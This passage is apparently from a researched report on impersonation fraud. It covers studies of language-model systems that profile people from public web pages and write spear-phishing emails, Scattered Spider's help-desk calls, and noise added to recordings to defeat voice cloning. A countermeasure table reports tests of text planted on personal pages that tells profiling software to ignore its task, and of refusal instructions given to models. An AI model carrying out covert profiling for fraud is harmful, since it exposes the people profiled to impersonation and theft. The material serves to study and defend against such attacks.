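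Some contact details should stay easy to find. The FBI recommends callback checks, and people who have no number on file can make them through a ministry's published switchboard. The Italian businessman could have called the switchboard and asked for Crosetto before sending the money.

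## Experiments in profiling people from public pages

The person who posed as Susie Wiles apparently had her contact list, but made some lawmakers suspicious by asking questions about the president she should have been able to answer. Someone impersonating a less famous person has even more to learn, such as whom that person works with and what would make a call from them seem natural. Public pages contain many of these facts, but until recently a person had to find and read them. Since 2024, several research teams have tested how well language models, the software behind chatbots, can do the reading.

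The models do it cheaply and get most facts right. The evidence that the extra detail makes a deception more convincing is weaker.

### Does personal detail persuade?

The best-known experiment used email rather than telephone calls. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers then sent them phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link, and counted the clicks.

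| Group | How the researchers produced the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Human experts | Wrote one message and sent it to the whole group | 54% |
| AI | Software researched each person and wrote each message | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, but a person could correct the research or the text | 56% |

For the two AI groups, the software usually read two to five web sources about each person before writing a profile. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described somebody else. The software's task was easier because the sign-up form had already supplied each person's affiliation and field.

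The experts did not tailor their message to individuals, so these results do not show that AI can match experts at tailoring. The experts wrote a single invitation to join an interdisciplinary research project, which suited almost any student or researcher, and it did as well as messages that mentioned the recipient's own work. The experiment therefore shows that research on individuals has become cheaper, but not that more personal detail makes a message more persuasive.

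Participants' explanations suggest that personal details made the messages more convincing. In a follow-up survey, about 40% of respondents in the AI groups said personalisation had made them trust the message, compared with about 20% in the expert group. But the groups clicked at almost the same rate, so people who received the general message must have had other reasons to trust it.

The groups were also too small to measure click rates precisely. The standard error of a click rate *p* in a group of *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. For a rate of 54% in a group of 25, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/25), or about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%.

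The difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 14 points, so the experiment might have produced these results even if the individually researched emails were 28 points more or less effective than the experts' message. Detecting a ten-point difference reliably would take nearly 400 people in each group. Only the gap of about 42 points between the control group and the others is too large to attribute to chance. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the journal version of the study, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, that the sample was too small to compare one language model with another.

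*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) had a much larger sample, about 7,700 people at a university that was running phishing awareness training. The researchers' software started with only a person's email address, searched the web for it, read the first five results and wrote a message. The share of recipients who clicked was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails personalised by the software and 24.2% for personalised emails that people researched and wrote themselves.

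Personal research did help in this experiment, and humans were still much better at using it. The two studies are compatible if what matters is whether a message fits the recipient's situation. One invitation can fit 25 students and researchers who might all want a research post, but one that fits everybody at a university is harder to write. Researching each person can achieve the same fit with a more varied group.

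Czybik and colleagues found the highest click rates among people with a low to medium amount of public information, rather than those with the most. People with long public records may be senior staff who receive many unsolicited messages and have learned to ignore them, or the software may have picked the wrong details from their records. A modest web presence does not necessarily make someone a poor target.

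Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than making a payment. The pump company's controller might open a link about a conference without hesitation but question a request for two million euros. These click rates are therefore better evidence about getting a target's attention than about completing a fraud.

### Stated, inferred and aggregated facts

Chen and colleagues divide what a stranger can learn about someone into three tiers by how much reasoning it takes. Stated facts, such as an email address or a job title, appear in plain words, and an ordinary search can find them. Inferred facts are implied by a single source, as when a remark about a local traffic rule implies a city. Aggregated facts require combining several sources.

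In one of their examples, the owner of an anonymous account posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from an academic conference, with the name hidden, and says it is for a first paper. In another post, the owner praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors and universities. If the city has only one university, that list may be enough to identify the account's owner.

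Chen and colleagues also describe a volunteer whose personal homepage linked to a social media account about hobbies. The volunteer posted from cafés near their workplace in one city, regularly posted from another city at weekends, and wrote about expensive restaurants in both. The software used these posts to infer the volunteer's weekly journey, the location of the family home and roughly how wealthy they were. The volunteer confirmed that all of this was correct.

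A routine like this is more useful to an impersonator than a single post. A stranger can learn from the airport photograph that the pump company's finance director is away today, but a pattern in her posts might show that she usually travels on Friday afternoons. The impersonator could then plan a call for when her colleagues would have trouble reaching her.

Language models were already good at inferring personal attributes from public posts in 2023. *Beyond Data Privacy*, a survey by Du, Li and colleagues (2025), describes an early test on posts by people using pseudonyms. The best models did about as well as human analysts, even though the analysts could consult extra context. Models can also work out where a photograph was taken, sometimes better than professional players of a location-guessing game.

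Du and colleagues give two reasons for caution about such results. Many tests used posts or images that researchers had chosen because they contained clues, whereas most of what people post reveals little. The researchers also told the models which attributes to look for, such as age or location, and an impersonator may not know what there is to find. The models' mistakes can also be systematic. When locating photographs, they tend to guess famous landmarks and places that appear often in their training data.

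### How accurate are the profiles?

Chen and colleagues built a system that has neither advantage. It starts with a person's full name and main affiliation, searches the web, reads the pages that look relevant and records facts about the person. It then looks for gaps in the profile and searches again. When a new page contradicts an old one, the system can correct or delete the earlier entry.

They tested it on 30 consenting researchers, all first authors of papers at a recent computer science conference, and had people check every fact. Three computer science doctoral students did the same task by hand.

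| Who built the profile | Time per person | Facts found | Facts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 minutes | 96 | 93% |
| The system with GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 70 | 92% |
| The system with GPT-4.1 | 14 minutes | 101 | 79% |
| Doctoral students | 18 minutes | 15 | 100% |

Chen and colleagues summarise their results as over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, but no single model in this table is shown to meet all three figures. The price is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes. GPT-4o met the accuracy and time targets but refused to profile 30% of the people. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

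The comparison with humans also has limits. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system found about 89 correct facts per person and 7 false ones, while the students found 15 correct facts and no false ones. Much of the difference was in accomplishments such as publications and awards, which academics list publicly and at length. People in a separate survey rated accomplishments among the least sensitive kinds of information, and health and finances as the most sensitive. The system found almost nothing about health or finances. The students were not professional investigators and may have stopped when they thought they had enough.

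The system had a clearer advantage in finding photographs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found a genuine picture of the right person in 83% of cases, compared with 40% for the students. Some face-replacement programs need only one picture, so an impersonator could get both a pretext and part of a likeness from the same search.

Almost all of this information came from the web during the search, not from the models' training. Without web access, most models either refused or produced a few details, nearly all of them wrong. Removing a page can therefore reduce what a model can find, if no copy survives elsewhere.

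In a second test, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds checked their own profiles. With GPT-4.1, the system took about six minutes per person and found 68 facts, of which the volunteers confirmed 92%. They confirmed only 70% of the web pages it had listed as sources. Three-quarters of the volunteers discovered information that somebody had published without their consent.

In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) used fewer sources but examined inference more closely. They recruited 14 cybersecurity professionals from their own network, all with public profiles on Facebook and LinkedIn. Their software collected what each profile stated, such as jobs, qualifications and places visited, and the participants marked the entries as correct, incorrect or missing.

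The software recorded 711 correct entries and 15 false ones, and missed 25. Its precision, the share of its entries that were correct, was 711/726, or 97.9%. Its recall, the share of the true entries that it found, was 711/736, or 96.6%. Researchers often combine these two figures into one score, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here was 97.3%. On the same pages, a conventional program that searches for fixed text patterns scored 28.0%, and another that recognises names, places and dates scored 17.3%.

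One participant's profile accounted for 20 of the 25 entries the software missed. It was the longest in the study, and the software found only 12 of its 28 professional certificates. Software like this may therefore miss some facts about people who have a very large amount of public material, but publishing that much is hardly a practical defence.

Participants may not remember everything they have made public, which would make the true recall lower than the reported 96.6%. If neither the software nor the participant noticed an old post, nobody counted it as missing. Casoria and Romano call their figure a lower bound because of this forgetting, but it would have the opposite effect.

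The software also inferred details that the profiles did not state, including each person's communication style, likely career path and access to systems and information at work. On a scale from 0 to 5, participants rated these inferences 4.73 on average, and those about access at work 4.57. The inference about access matters most for defrauding a company, because it could help a stranger pick out somebody like the pump company's controller from a list of employees.

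Self-ratings are weak evidence for the vaguer inferences. People often agree with a flattering or general description of themselves, and "communicates in a professional tone" would suit most people with a LinkedIn profile. The participants' answers to open questions were also less favourable than their ratings. Four of the 14 complained of incorrect data, and four mentioned outdated content.

All these groups are small and mostly consist of people who are easy to find online. Du and colleagues explain that there is still no generally accepted test because a good one would need a large collection of real people's posts, labelled with the sensitive facts a model is supposed to discover. Publishing such a collection would expose those people. Some researchers use posts from invented people instead, but these may be tidier than real ones.

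### Predicting what someone will respond to

Casoria and Romano also asked how useful a profile would be for manipulating somebody. They questioned the participants rather than trying to deceive them. Each participant got 12 questions about how they would like to be approached, covering career opportunities, communication style and personal interests. For each question, the participant ranked four possible answers based on their own profile, and the software predicted the ranking.

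They scored each prediction with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four answers form six pairs. If *C* is the number of pairs that the software put in the same order as the participant and *D* is the number it put in the opposite order, then

tau = (*C* − *D*) / 6

A perfect prediction scores 1, a completely reversed one −1, and guessing averages 0. The software averaged 0.36, meaning it put about four of the six pairs in the right order, compared with three for guessing. It correctly predicted a participant's first choice 52% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

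The software was best at predicting how people liked to communicate, with an average of 0.54, and worst at predicting which personal interests would appeal to them, at 0.23. This fits the available evidence, since almost every post gives some indication of how its writer communicates, while a photograph of a sailing trip may reflect a lasting hobby or a single weekend.

The result is real but modest, and far from showing that these people would fall for a fraud. Ranking options in a questionnaire involves no suspicion, pressure or money. Thirteen of the 14 participants, who work in security, rated the potential of such profiles for social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access) at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their opinion is informed, but no one tested it by trying to manipulate them.

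### The cost of 1,000 profiles

The prices in these studies cover different amounts of work, but all are low.

| Study | What the price covers | Cost for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | A web search on an email address and a personal message | About $30 |
| Heiding and colleagues | A short profile and a personal message | About $40 |
| Casoria and Romano | A profile from two social networks, with inferences | $140 to $180 |
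| Chen and colleagues | About 96 facts from across the web | Up to $3,000 |

Heiding and colleagues timed themselves researching four people by hand and took an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds per person. At that rate, 1,000 profiles would take about 391 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work. The labour would cost about $13,500 at the average American wage the researchers used, $34.55 an hour.

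The saving is smaller where wages are low. At $5.47 an hour, the Russian average they also used, the same work would cost about $2,100, less than the upper price for Chen and colleagues' system. A gang with cheap labour could therefore have afforded profiles before language models existed. Software may reduce the time and skill needed more than the cost, since it can profile many people at once and does not require workers who can read the target's language.

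These prices leave out the cost of building the software. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took about 260 hours of an engineer's time, worth $16,120. That would add about $16 per profile if the software were used for 1,000 profiles, but only 16 cents if it were used for 100,000. Coding assistants have probably reduced this cost since.

They also estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. This figure is much less certain than the costs, because they had no data on how often a click leads to a payment and instead used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers. Depending on the rate, a fraudster would have to target between about 2,900 and 54,000 people to recover the cost of the software.

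Low prices matter most to groups that contact many people and deceive only a few. The defendants in New York allegedly targeted thousands of companies. Researching one employee at each of 2,000 companies by hand would take about 780 hours, mostly spent on companies that never reply. At 16 cents a profile, software could do the same research for $320. There is no evidence linking the defendants to such software, but a group working on that scale can now approach many companies and still know something about each.

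### Using several details at once

A caller who mentions several facts needs all of them to be right, so even 90% accuracy leaves a considerable chance of a mistake. Suppose an impersonator rings the pump company's controller and mentions the school the finance director's son attends, the panel she spoke on last month and the name of her assistant. If each detail has a 90% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and the caller would get something wrong in more than a quarter of such calls. With ten details, the chance of getting everything right falls to about 35%.

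However, errors are unlikely to be completely independent. If the software confuses the director with another woman of the same name, most of the profile will be wrong at once. Suppose that 4% of profiles describe the wrong person, as Heiding and colleagues found, and that every detail in them is false. For overall accuracy to stay at 90%, about 94% of the details in the remaining profiles must be correct. The chance that three details are all correct then becomes 0.96 × 0.9375³, or about 79%. Clustered errors help the impersonator by leaving more profiles entirely correct.

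Accuracy also varies by type of information. In Chen and colleagues' first test, the system with GPT-4.1 was right about educational history 91% of the time, but about personality and values only 21% of the time. A careful impersonator would prefer facts that several pages confirm, and might use only one of them. Since a general message did as well as detailed ones in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, adding details to a call could increase the risk of a mistake without making the caller much more believable.

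Even 100 accurate public facts would not answer a question about a private conversation, like the one that exposed the caller at Ferrari.

### Six reasons why profiling works

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to six properties of public information. The first is persistence. Archives and copies keep a page available after its publisher deletes it. The second is linkability, which lets software connect pages about the same person. For example, a professional profile may link to a personal site, or somebody may use one username everywhere.

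Readability means that software can extract information people don't think of as searchable, such as the writing on a whiteboard in a photograph. Files can also contain hidden details. Of the 49 documents the system collected, 15 exposed the author's name and the software used. Seven of 49 images still held data from the camera, sometimes including the location. Identifiability is how easily a few facts single somebody out. A rare name or username makes it much easier to find the right person.

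The last two properties are inferability and composability, which correspond to the second and third tiers of the profile. People's likes and follows can reveal political views they have never stated, and a workplace combined with public records of gym visits can reveal a daily route.

Several of these properties are useful to the people concerned. The pump company's controller may want recruiters to find his professional profile, and a rare name helps a scientist get credit for her papers. It is therefore hard to remove these properties without losing their benefits.

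### Testing the countermeasures

Chen and colleagues used four language models to test measures against profiling that AI companies and the people targeted could take. They counted a measure as successful if the model refused, produced unusable output or accepted false information planted to mislead it.

| Countermeasure | Who would use it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions that tell a model to refuse profiling | AI companies | 7% success with one model at one stage of the work, otherwise none |
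| Text on a personal page that tells software to ignore the task | The person profiled | 0.23% success with one model, none with the others |
| False facts on a personal page | The person profiled | 0.23% success with one model, none with the others |
| Both kinds of text together | The person profiled | None |
| Fewer links between profiles, no hidden file data, less use of full names | Publishers | No test |

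Although the standing instructions failed, AI companies can evidently enforce a rule more strictly in their own products than in models that other people build into their software. Google's research assistant, which also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused all 30 profiling requests in the first test, while Gemini refused in only about 3% of cases in Chen and colleagues' own system.

Refusing every request about a named person would also block a lot of legitimate work, because journalists, recruiters and people preparing for a meeting make similar requests. Chen and colleagues suggest that companies look for repeated patterns of profiling and that platforms limit how fast software can collect pages. They tested neither idea, and looking for patterns would not catch a fraudster who runs an openly available model, the only kind Czybik and colleagues used, on his own computer.

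Planting false facts on a website seems to give a person almost no protection, at least in the forms the researchers tried, and it could also mislead an employer or a friend. Asking publishers to remove information worked better in a few cases. Chen and colleagues helped volunteers write requests that named the exact pages and what they revealed, and some publishers deleted both the original material and later copies. The paper gives no count of requests or refusals, so the success rate is unclear.

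Among the untested measures, those for publishers are the most promising. A university can remove location data from every photograph it uploads without asking each student to do so, and it loses almost nothing by doing this. Leaving winners' full names out of an announcement is harder, because the winners may want the credit.

### Attackers who study their targets

Real attackers already research people this way. Casoria and Romano list eight campaigns in which groups studied public profiles before approaching anyone. Groups linked to North Korea posed as recruiters on professional networks to reach software developers and defence staff. Another North Korean group and an Iranian one invented journalists and researchers to win the trust of academics, policy experts and political figures. The criminal group Exotic Lily created fake employee identities from professional profiles and a business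 directory. Two other groups phoned company help desks.

Most of these attackers invented a person instead of copying a real one, so they didn't need anyone's likeness. They used their research mainly to choose the target and make the approach plausible. For example, a fake recruiter has to offer a job that suits the target's experience, which a professional profile describes in detail.

Casoria and Romano's list does not show that any of these groups used language models for their research. Google described Exotic Lily's methods in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Studying a target's public profile is therefore an established method, and the experiments show how much less time and money it now takes.

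## Staff directories and calls to help desks

Voice phishing means deceiving someone by telephone into giving money, information or access. Most of the impersonators described so far posed as somebody important, but a caller who poses as an ordinary employee can do just as much damage and may not need a cloned voice. The group Scattered Spider has specialised in such calls. Its 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts cost an estimated $100 million (Martin, 2026, *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*), about four times what Arup lost.

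### Why a job title can pass for identification

Employees call the help desk when they can't log in. Its agents can issue a new password and reset multi-factor authentication, the extra check, such as a code on a phone, meant to stop someone who has stolen a password. An employee who has lost their phone and forgotten their password can't prove who they are in the usual ways, so the agent has to rely on what the caller knows.

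A staff directory may contain many of the details an employee would use to prove their identity. If someone calls a company's help desk claiming to be its controller, the agent might ask for the controller's job title, office and manager's name. A stranger could probably find all three from the controller's professional profile and the company's leadership page.

Asking callers to name their manager is a much weaker identity check when the answer is published. If genuine employees answer correctly 98% of the time and impostors guess correctly 2% of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by 49. If 80% of impostors can look the name up, a correct answer multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

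Help desk agents can rarely identify a caller by voice. If each employee calls twice a year and 40 agents share the calls, a given agent will speak to a given employee about once in 20 years, so an impersonator only has to sound like somebody who might hold the job. A cloned voice would be more useful at a small company where the agent knows everybody.

Agents also have reason to be lenient because nearly every caller is genuine. Suppose a help desk handles 1,000 resets a month, one of them for an impostor, and a strict check wrongly rejects 2% of genuine staff. The check would lock out about 20 employees for each impostor it could stop. Agents would hear complaints from those employees but might never learn that a caller was an impostor.

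### The calls to Clorox

A lawsuit provides some of the most detailed public evidence about such calls. In July 2025, the American cleaning products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over an attack in 2023. According to SecurityWeek, people linked the attack to Scattered Spider at the time, but nobody has confirmed the link.

The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* summarises Clorox's complaint. On 11 August 2023, a caller posing as an employee asked the help desk for a new password, and an agent provided one without checking the caller's identity. In that call and others the same day, the help desk reset the employee's multi-factor authentication several times and changed the phone number that received login codes. The caller used the account to gather information about Clorox, then persuaded the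 help desk to reset the account of a second employee, who worked in IT security.

Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but it still had to take its systems offline and process orders by hand. It is seeking $380 million, including $49 million for repairing the damage.

Clorox's procedure for these calls required agents to direct callers to an online tool for verifying their identity, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). If the tool was unavailable, agents had to ask for the manager's name and the employee's username, then email both the employee and the manager after the reset. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes three partial transcripts in which agents allegedly asked no such questions.

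Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help desk services, which it "reasonably performed". It also blamed Clorox's own security. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case continue, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*.

If Clorox's account is right, the caller needed to know little more than an employee's name. But following the procedure might not have stopped a caller who had researched the employee, because a professional profile can reveal somebody's manager and usernames often follow the same pattern as email addresses. The email to the manager looks like better protection, because the manager could have asked the employee about the reset. It would have arrived too late to prevent the first login, but it might have shortened those three hours.

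### Casinos, courts and retailers

Krebs (2025), in *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group*, describes Scattered Spider as a loosely affiliated, English-speaking group that steals data for ransom, often by impersonating employees or contractors to help desks. According to a US Department of Justice (2024) indictment, alleged members mainly targeted large companies and the suppliers that run their telecommunications, IT and outsourced business services. Help desk agents at a supplier are even less likely than a company's own agents to know the company's employees.

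Scattered Spider attacked two casino companies, MGM and Caesars, in 2023. Caesars told US regulators that its intruders had deceived an outsourced IT support supplier. In the popular account of the MGM attack, the callers found an employee on LinkedIn and then rang the help desk. An outside commentator describes a similar sequence in ITPro's *US authorities arrest five alleged members of Scattered Spider collective*, but this is weaker evidence than a company statement or a court document.

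In September 2025, prosecutors unsealed a complaint in New Jersey against a British man they accuse of belonging to the group. The US Department of Justice alleges that he and others carried out at least 120 intrusions and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransom. According to The Record, nearly all the attacks in the complaint involved calling a help desk to ask for a password reset.

The man's alleged targets included the US federal courts. Fortune (2025) reports that in January 2025 he persuaded the courts' help desk to reset one person's password, then used it to take over two other accounts, including a magistrate judge's. He and others allegedly searched the judge's email for "subpoena" and the group's name. The US charges remain unproven, but in June 2026 he pleaded guilty in London to a separate attack on the city's transport authority (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers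 Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*). He and another man were sentenced to prison in July (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks*).

In July 2025, British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over cyberattacks that spring on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. Marks & Spencer's chairman told members of parliament that month that the intruders had impersonated someone whose details they had, and that they had got in partly through a third party. He did not explain where the details came from.

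A luxury jewellery retailer suffered a similar attack in May 2025. *The FBI wrote down the Scattered Spider playbook* (Cardiet, 2026) summarises a 35-page criminal complaint about it. Callers posing as employees asked the help desk to reset those employees' passwords and the phones they used for authentication. Within two to three hours, the callers gained control of three accounts, two of which belonged to IT administrators. They copied at least 77 gigabytes of data over three days.

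Intruders demanded about $8 million from a retailer. The retailer paid nothing but still lost at least $2 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group "Scattered Spider" Arrested in Finland*. The defendant is presumed innocent.

Cardiet, who works for a company that sells attack-detection software, describes the group's members as young native English speakers who are very good on the phone, and does not mention voice cloning. Cardiet adds that such a caller "sounds exactly like the employee", but this is true only because the agent doesn't know what the employee sounds like.

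### The Salesforce thefts

In 2025, callers also stole data from companies that used Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. Casoria and Romano attribute these thefts to a group called UNC6040, which they say researched job roles and then used voice phishing. They list help desks among its targets. However, Google's security researchers reported in June 2025 that the callers rang employees, posed as IT support, and persuaded them to connect software the callers controlled to the company's Salesforce data.

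These callers posed as IT support, reversing the roles in the Clorox calls, but sounding like a particular person mattered just as little. Few employees of a large company could recognise everybody in IT support, and support workers have an ordinary reason to ring strangers about their computers. The callers mainly had to find someone with access to the data, and job titles may suggest who has it.

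Google later disclosed that intruders had taken data from one of its own Salesforce databases. It described the data as basic and largely public business information, such as company names and contact details. Even so, a ready-made list of business contacts would save an impersonator a lot of searching.

### Where the callers got their facts

*Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), an advisory by the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their Canadian, Australian and British counterparts, describes the group's public and non-public sources in general terms. The group searches social media for employees' roles and interests, and business websites for roles and contact details. It also uses leaked databases and commercial intelligence tools, and buys passwords on criminal marketplaces.

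Callers also get information from the companies themselves. According to the advisory, they often call several times, first to learn how the company resets passwords and then to gather the details they need about a particular employee. They may therefore be able to get a fact that is in no directory or leaked database, such as an employee number, by asking a helpful member of staff.

The evidence about individual attacks is much thinner.

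| Attack | Reported use of public profiles | Reported use of leaked, stolen or purchased data |
|---|---|---|
| MGM and Caesars, 2023 | Research into roles and colleagues, according to Casoria and Romano | None reported in these accounts |
| Clorox, 2023 | None reported | Information from the first stolen account helped the caller reach the second |
| US federal courts, 2025 | None reported | None reported for the first account |
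| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | None reported | The intruders had somebody's details, but their origin is unknown |
| Jewellery retailer, 2025 | None reported | Stolen ordinary accounts gave access to administrators' passwords |
| Salesforce thefts, 2025 | Research into job roles, according to Casoria and Romano | None reported in these accounts |

The callers may have done research that the public record does not show. Much of the Clorox complaint is redacted, and prosecutors do not need to explain how a caller chose a name to prove an intrusion. At the jewellery retailer, two of the first three accounts belonged to IT administrators, which would be unlikely if the callers had picked employees at random. They could have found the administrators' job titles on professional profiles, bought a list or asked another employee.

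The Clorox and court cases also show why hiding the profiles of powerful employees gives limited protection. An intruder may need the public directory only for the name of the first employee to impersonate. Once inside any account, the intruder can often read the company's internal directory, which is more complete.

### Measuring what an organisation exposes

In *Panning for Gold* (2017), Edwards, Larson and colleagues tested how much of this research could be automated using public pages. They first interviewed six testers whom companies pay to try to deceive their staff. The testers separated facts that an attack requires from facts that only make it more convincing. For a telephone attack, they needed a phone number and someone's name, job title and position in the company. Knowing the company's suppliers made the call more convincing.

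Five of the six testers used telephone attacks, and they reported getting a password or other information they wanted in most of their assignments. The testers usually avoided targeting IT and security staff, because they are harder to deceive. But such staff can still be worth impersonating. The callers at the jewellery retailer posed as IT administrators.

Edwards and colleagues then built software to identify a company's employees among its social media contacts. They tested it on 17 law firms, because many law firms publish staff lists that the results could be checked against. The firms were connected to 3,753 Twitter accounts, but the researchers confirmed only 20 as belonging to employees. The most useful clue was whether the account holder's name appeared elsewhere on the firm's website.

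On average, the software found 90% of the confirmed employees, but only 58% of the accounts it selected were correct. Some of the accounts counted as wrong may have belonged to new or former employees missing from the staff lists. There were only 20 confirmed employees, so missing one more would have lowered the 90% figure by five percentage points.

The researchers also ran the software on 13 water, gas and electricity companies. They report that it narrowed 15,551 connected accounts down to 128 employees, although their figures for individual companies add up to 17,025 accounts and 138 employees. They concluded that the software had found enough information to start sophisticated email and telephone attacks on employees at all but one of the companies.

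That conclusion is probably right for most of the companies but less certain for some. At two of them, the software found only one supposed employee. If it was as accurate as in the law-firm test, there was about a 42% chance at each company that it had found the wrong person.

The email addresses and about 900 telephone numbers that the software found all came from the companies' websites. Employees' own accounts showed their photographs, their friends and signs of their daily routine. Telling staff to be careful on social media would therefore have left the contact details online.

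A later study, *Plenty of Phish in the Sea* (2020), examined public data on 30 organisations and found that 83% exposed several kinds of information useful for a targeted phishing email. Freely available tools mainly automate the search for such information, and a study summarised in ERCIM News, a European research magazine, found none that automated a whole attack. Language models have since made it easy to profile individual employees as well.

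These studies measure what a stranger could find, but they do little to predict which companies criminals will attack. If 12 of 13 companies expose enough information for a telephone attack, that exposure hardly distinguishes future victims from other companies. How the help desk responds may matter more.

### Who else uses a directory

Most people who use a staff directory have good reasons. A patient may want to know which consultant runs a clinic, and a customer may need the person who handles complaints. Reporters use directories to find out who is responsible for a decision. Someone offered a job can check that the recruiter works for the company, which gives some protection against the fake recruiters that North Korean groups have used.

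Edwards and colleagues' testers recommended that companies review their websites and ask, for example, whether every employee's direct contact details need to be public. But the researchers acknowledge that companies have to disclose much of the useful information in the normal course of business. Taking direct numbers off a website would also do little to prevent calls to a help desk, which usually has one number for everybody.

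Some companies have gone further and removed their leadership pages. This may have other benefits, but it is an inefficient way to fix a weak identity check, because it inconveniences every outsider who uses the page and leaves the same names on professional profiles and conference programmes. A better check inconveniences only the employees who need a reset, and it still works if a stranger knows the whole organisation chart.

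### What changed in identity checks

After the attacks on retailers, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in May 2025 to review how their help desks identify staff before resetting passwords, especially staff with powerful accounts. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, advised companies not to rely on birth dates or the last digits of Social Security numbers, because the hacking group Scattered Spider often had them. It recommended checks such as seeing the employee on camera or calling them on a registered number.

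The testers in the 2017 study had already suggested challenge-and-response procedures for support calls. The updated FBI and CISA advisory refers readers to the British guidance. Its own list of protections includes staff training and stronger multi-factor authentication, but no specific check for people who ring a help desk. Cardiet points out that relying on multi-factor authentication has a weakness, because a successful reset gives the impostor a new, valid second factor.

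One recommended check is to call the employee back. This tests whether the caller controls the employee's phone, so details from a staff directory don't help an impersonator pass it. But Scattered Spider has persuaded mobile companies to transfer employees' numbers to its own SIM cards, and the Clorox agent allegedly changed the number on file at the caller's request. A help desk therefore has to verify requests to change a phone number as carefully as requests to reset a password.

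A help desk can ask the employee's manager, who knows the employee, to confirm the request. However, an impostor might ring the manager first, using a clone of the employee's voice because the manager would recognise the real one. If the help desk checks the caller's face on camera, an impostor would have to fake the face, and the staff directory may supply the one photograph that some live fakes need. Asking the employee to visit an office with identification avoids these problems but is impractical for many people who work from home.

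There is little public evidence that any of these changes has worked. Calls to the jewellery retailer's help desk were still succeeding in May 2025, 20 months after the casino attacks, though the retailer may not have adopted stricter checks by then. If such attacks have become less common since, the arrests could be the reason. A company could test a change by hiring people to ring its help desk before and after it and counting how many resets they obtain, but none of the attacked companies appears to have published such a test.

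## Altering recordings so that they cannot be cloned

Some researchers hope to make voices harder to clone by adding protective noise to recordings before publication. People would hear the same speaker saying the same words, but cloning software would copy the voice badly. Like a stricter help desk check, this would make public information less useful to an impersonator without removing any of it.

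Altering recordings would suit someone like the pump company's finance director, who has to speak in public and can't easily take recordings of her results calls offline. In tests, the added noise works well against cloning software that uses the altered recording as it is, but much less well if someone cleans the recording first.

### How protective noise works

Many cloning systems reduce a sample of speech to a list of numbers that describes the voice. Protective noise is meant to change that list a lot while changing the sound very little. Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023), in *AntiFake*, write this as an optimisation problem:

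maximise over *δ*: *D*(*g*(*x* + *δ*), *g*(*x*)) − *α* × *M*(*δ*)

Here *x* is the original recording, a series of numbers, and *δ* is the change to each number, so *x* + *δ* is the version the speaker publishes. The network *g* turns speech into a description of the voice, and *D* is the distance between two descriptions. *M* measures how noticeable the change is to a listener, and the positive number *α* sets how heavily to penalise a noticeable change.

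Many versions also set a hard limit on how much each number in the recording can change. The limit is |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*, where *δᵢ* is the change to the *i*-th number and *ε* is the largest change allowed. The software calculates whether to raise or lower each number to improve the result, changes them all slightly, and repeats this many times (1,000 in AntiFake).

Tiny changes to a recording can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Five seconds of speech at 16,000 numbers per second contains 80,000 numbers. In a simplified model where each number affects the description of the voice equally, 80,000 small changes in the helpful direction add up, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. The random changes typically have the same effect as only about 283 (√80,000) coordinated ones, so coordinating all 80,000 is about 283 times as effective. Real networks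 are more complicated and the advantage is much smaller, but coordinated changes still have more effect than random ones.

AntiFake's results depend strongly on *α*, which sets the penalty on noticeable noise. Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, tested different values of *α* against one cloning system. With a heavy penalty, the altered recordings scored 3.8 out of 5 for sound quality, but speaker-verification software, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, rejected only 3% to 6% of the clones. With a light penalty, the software rejected 91% to 96% of the clones, but the recordings scored only 1.6 for sound quality.

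### Protection against an unknown cloning system

A speaker can't know which cloning system a fraudster will use, so Yu and colleagues designed AntiFake's noise to mislead four voice-describing networks at once, hoping it would also mislead others.

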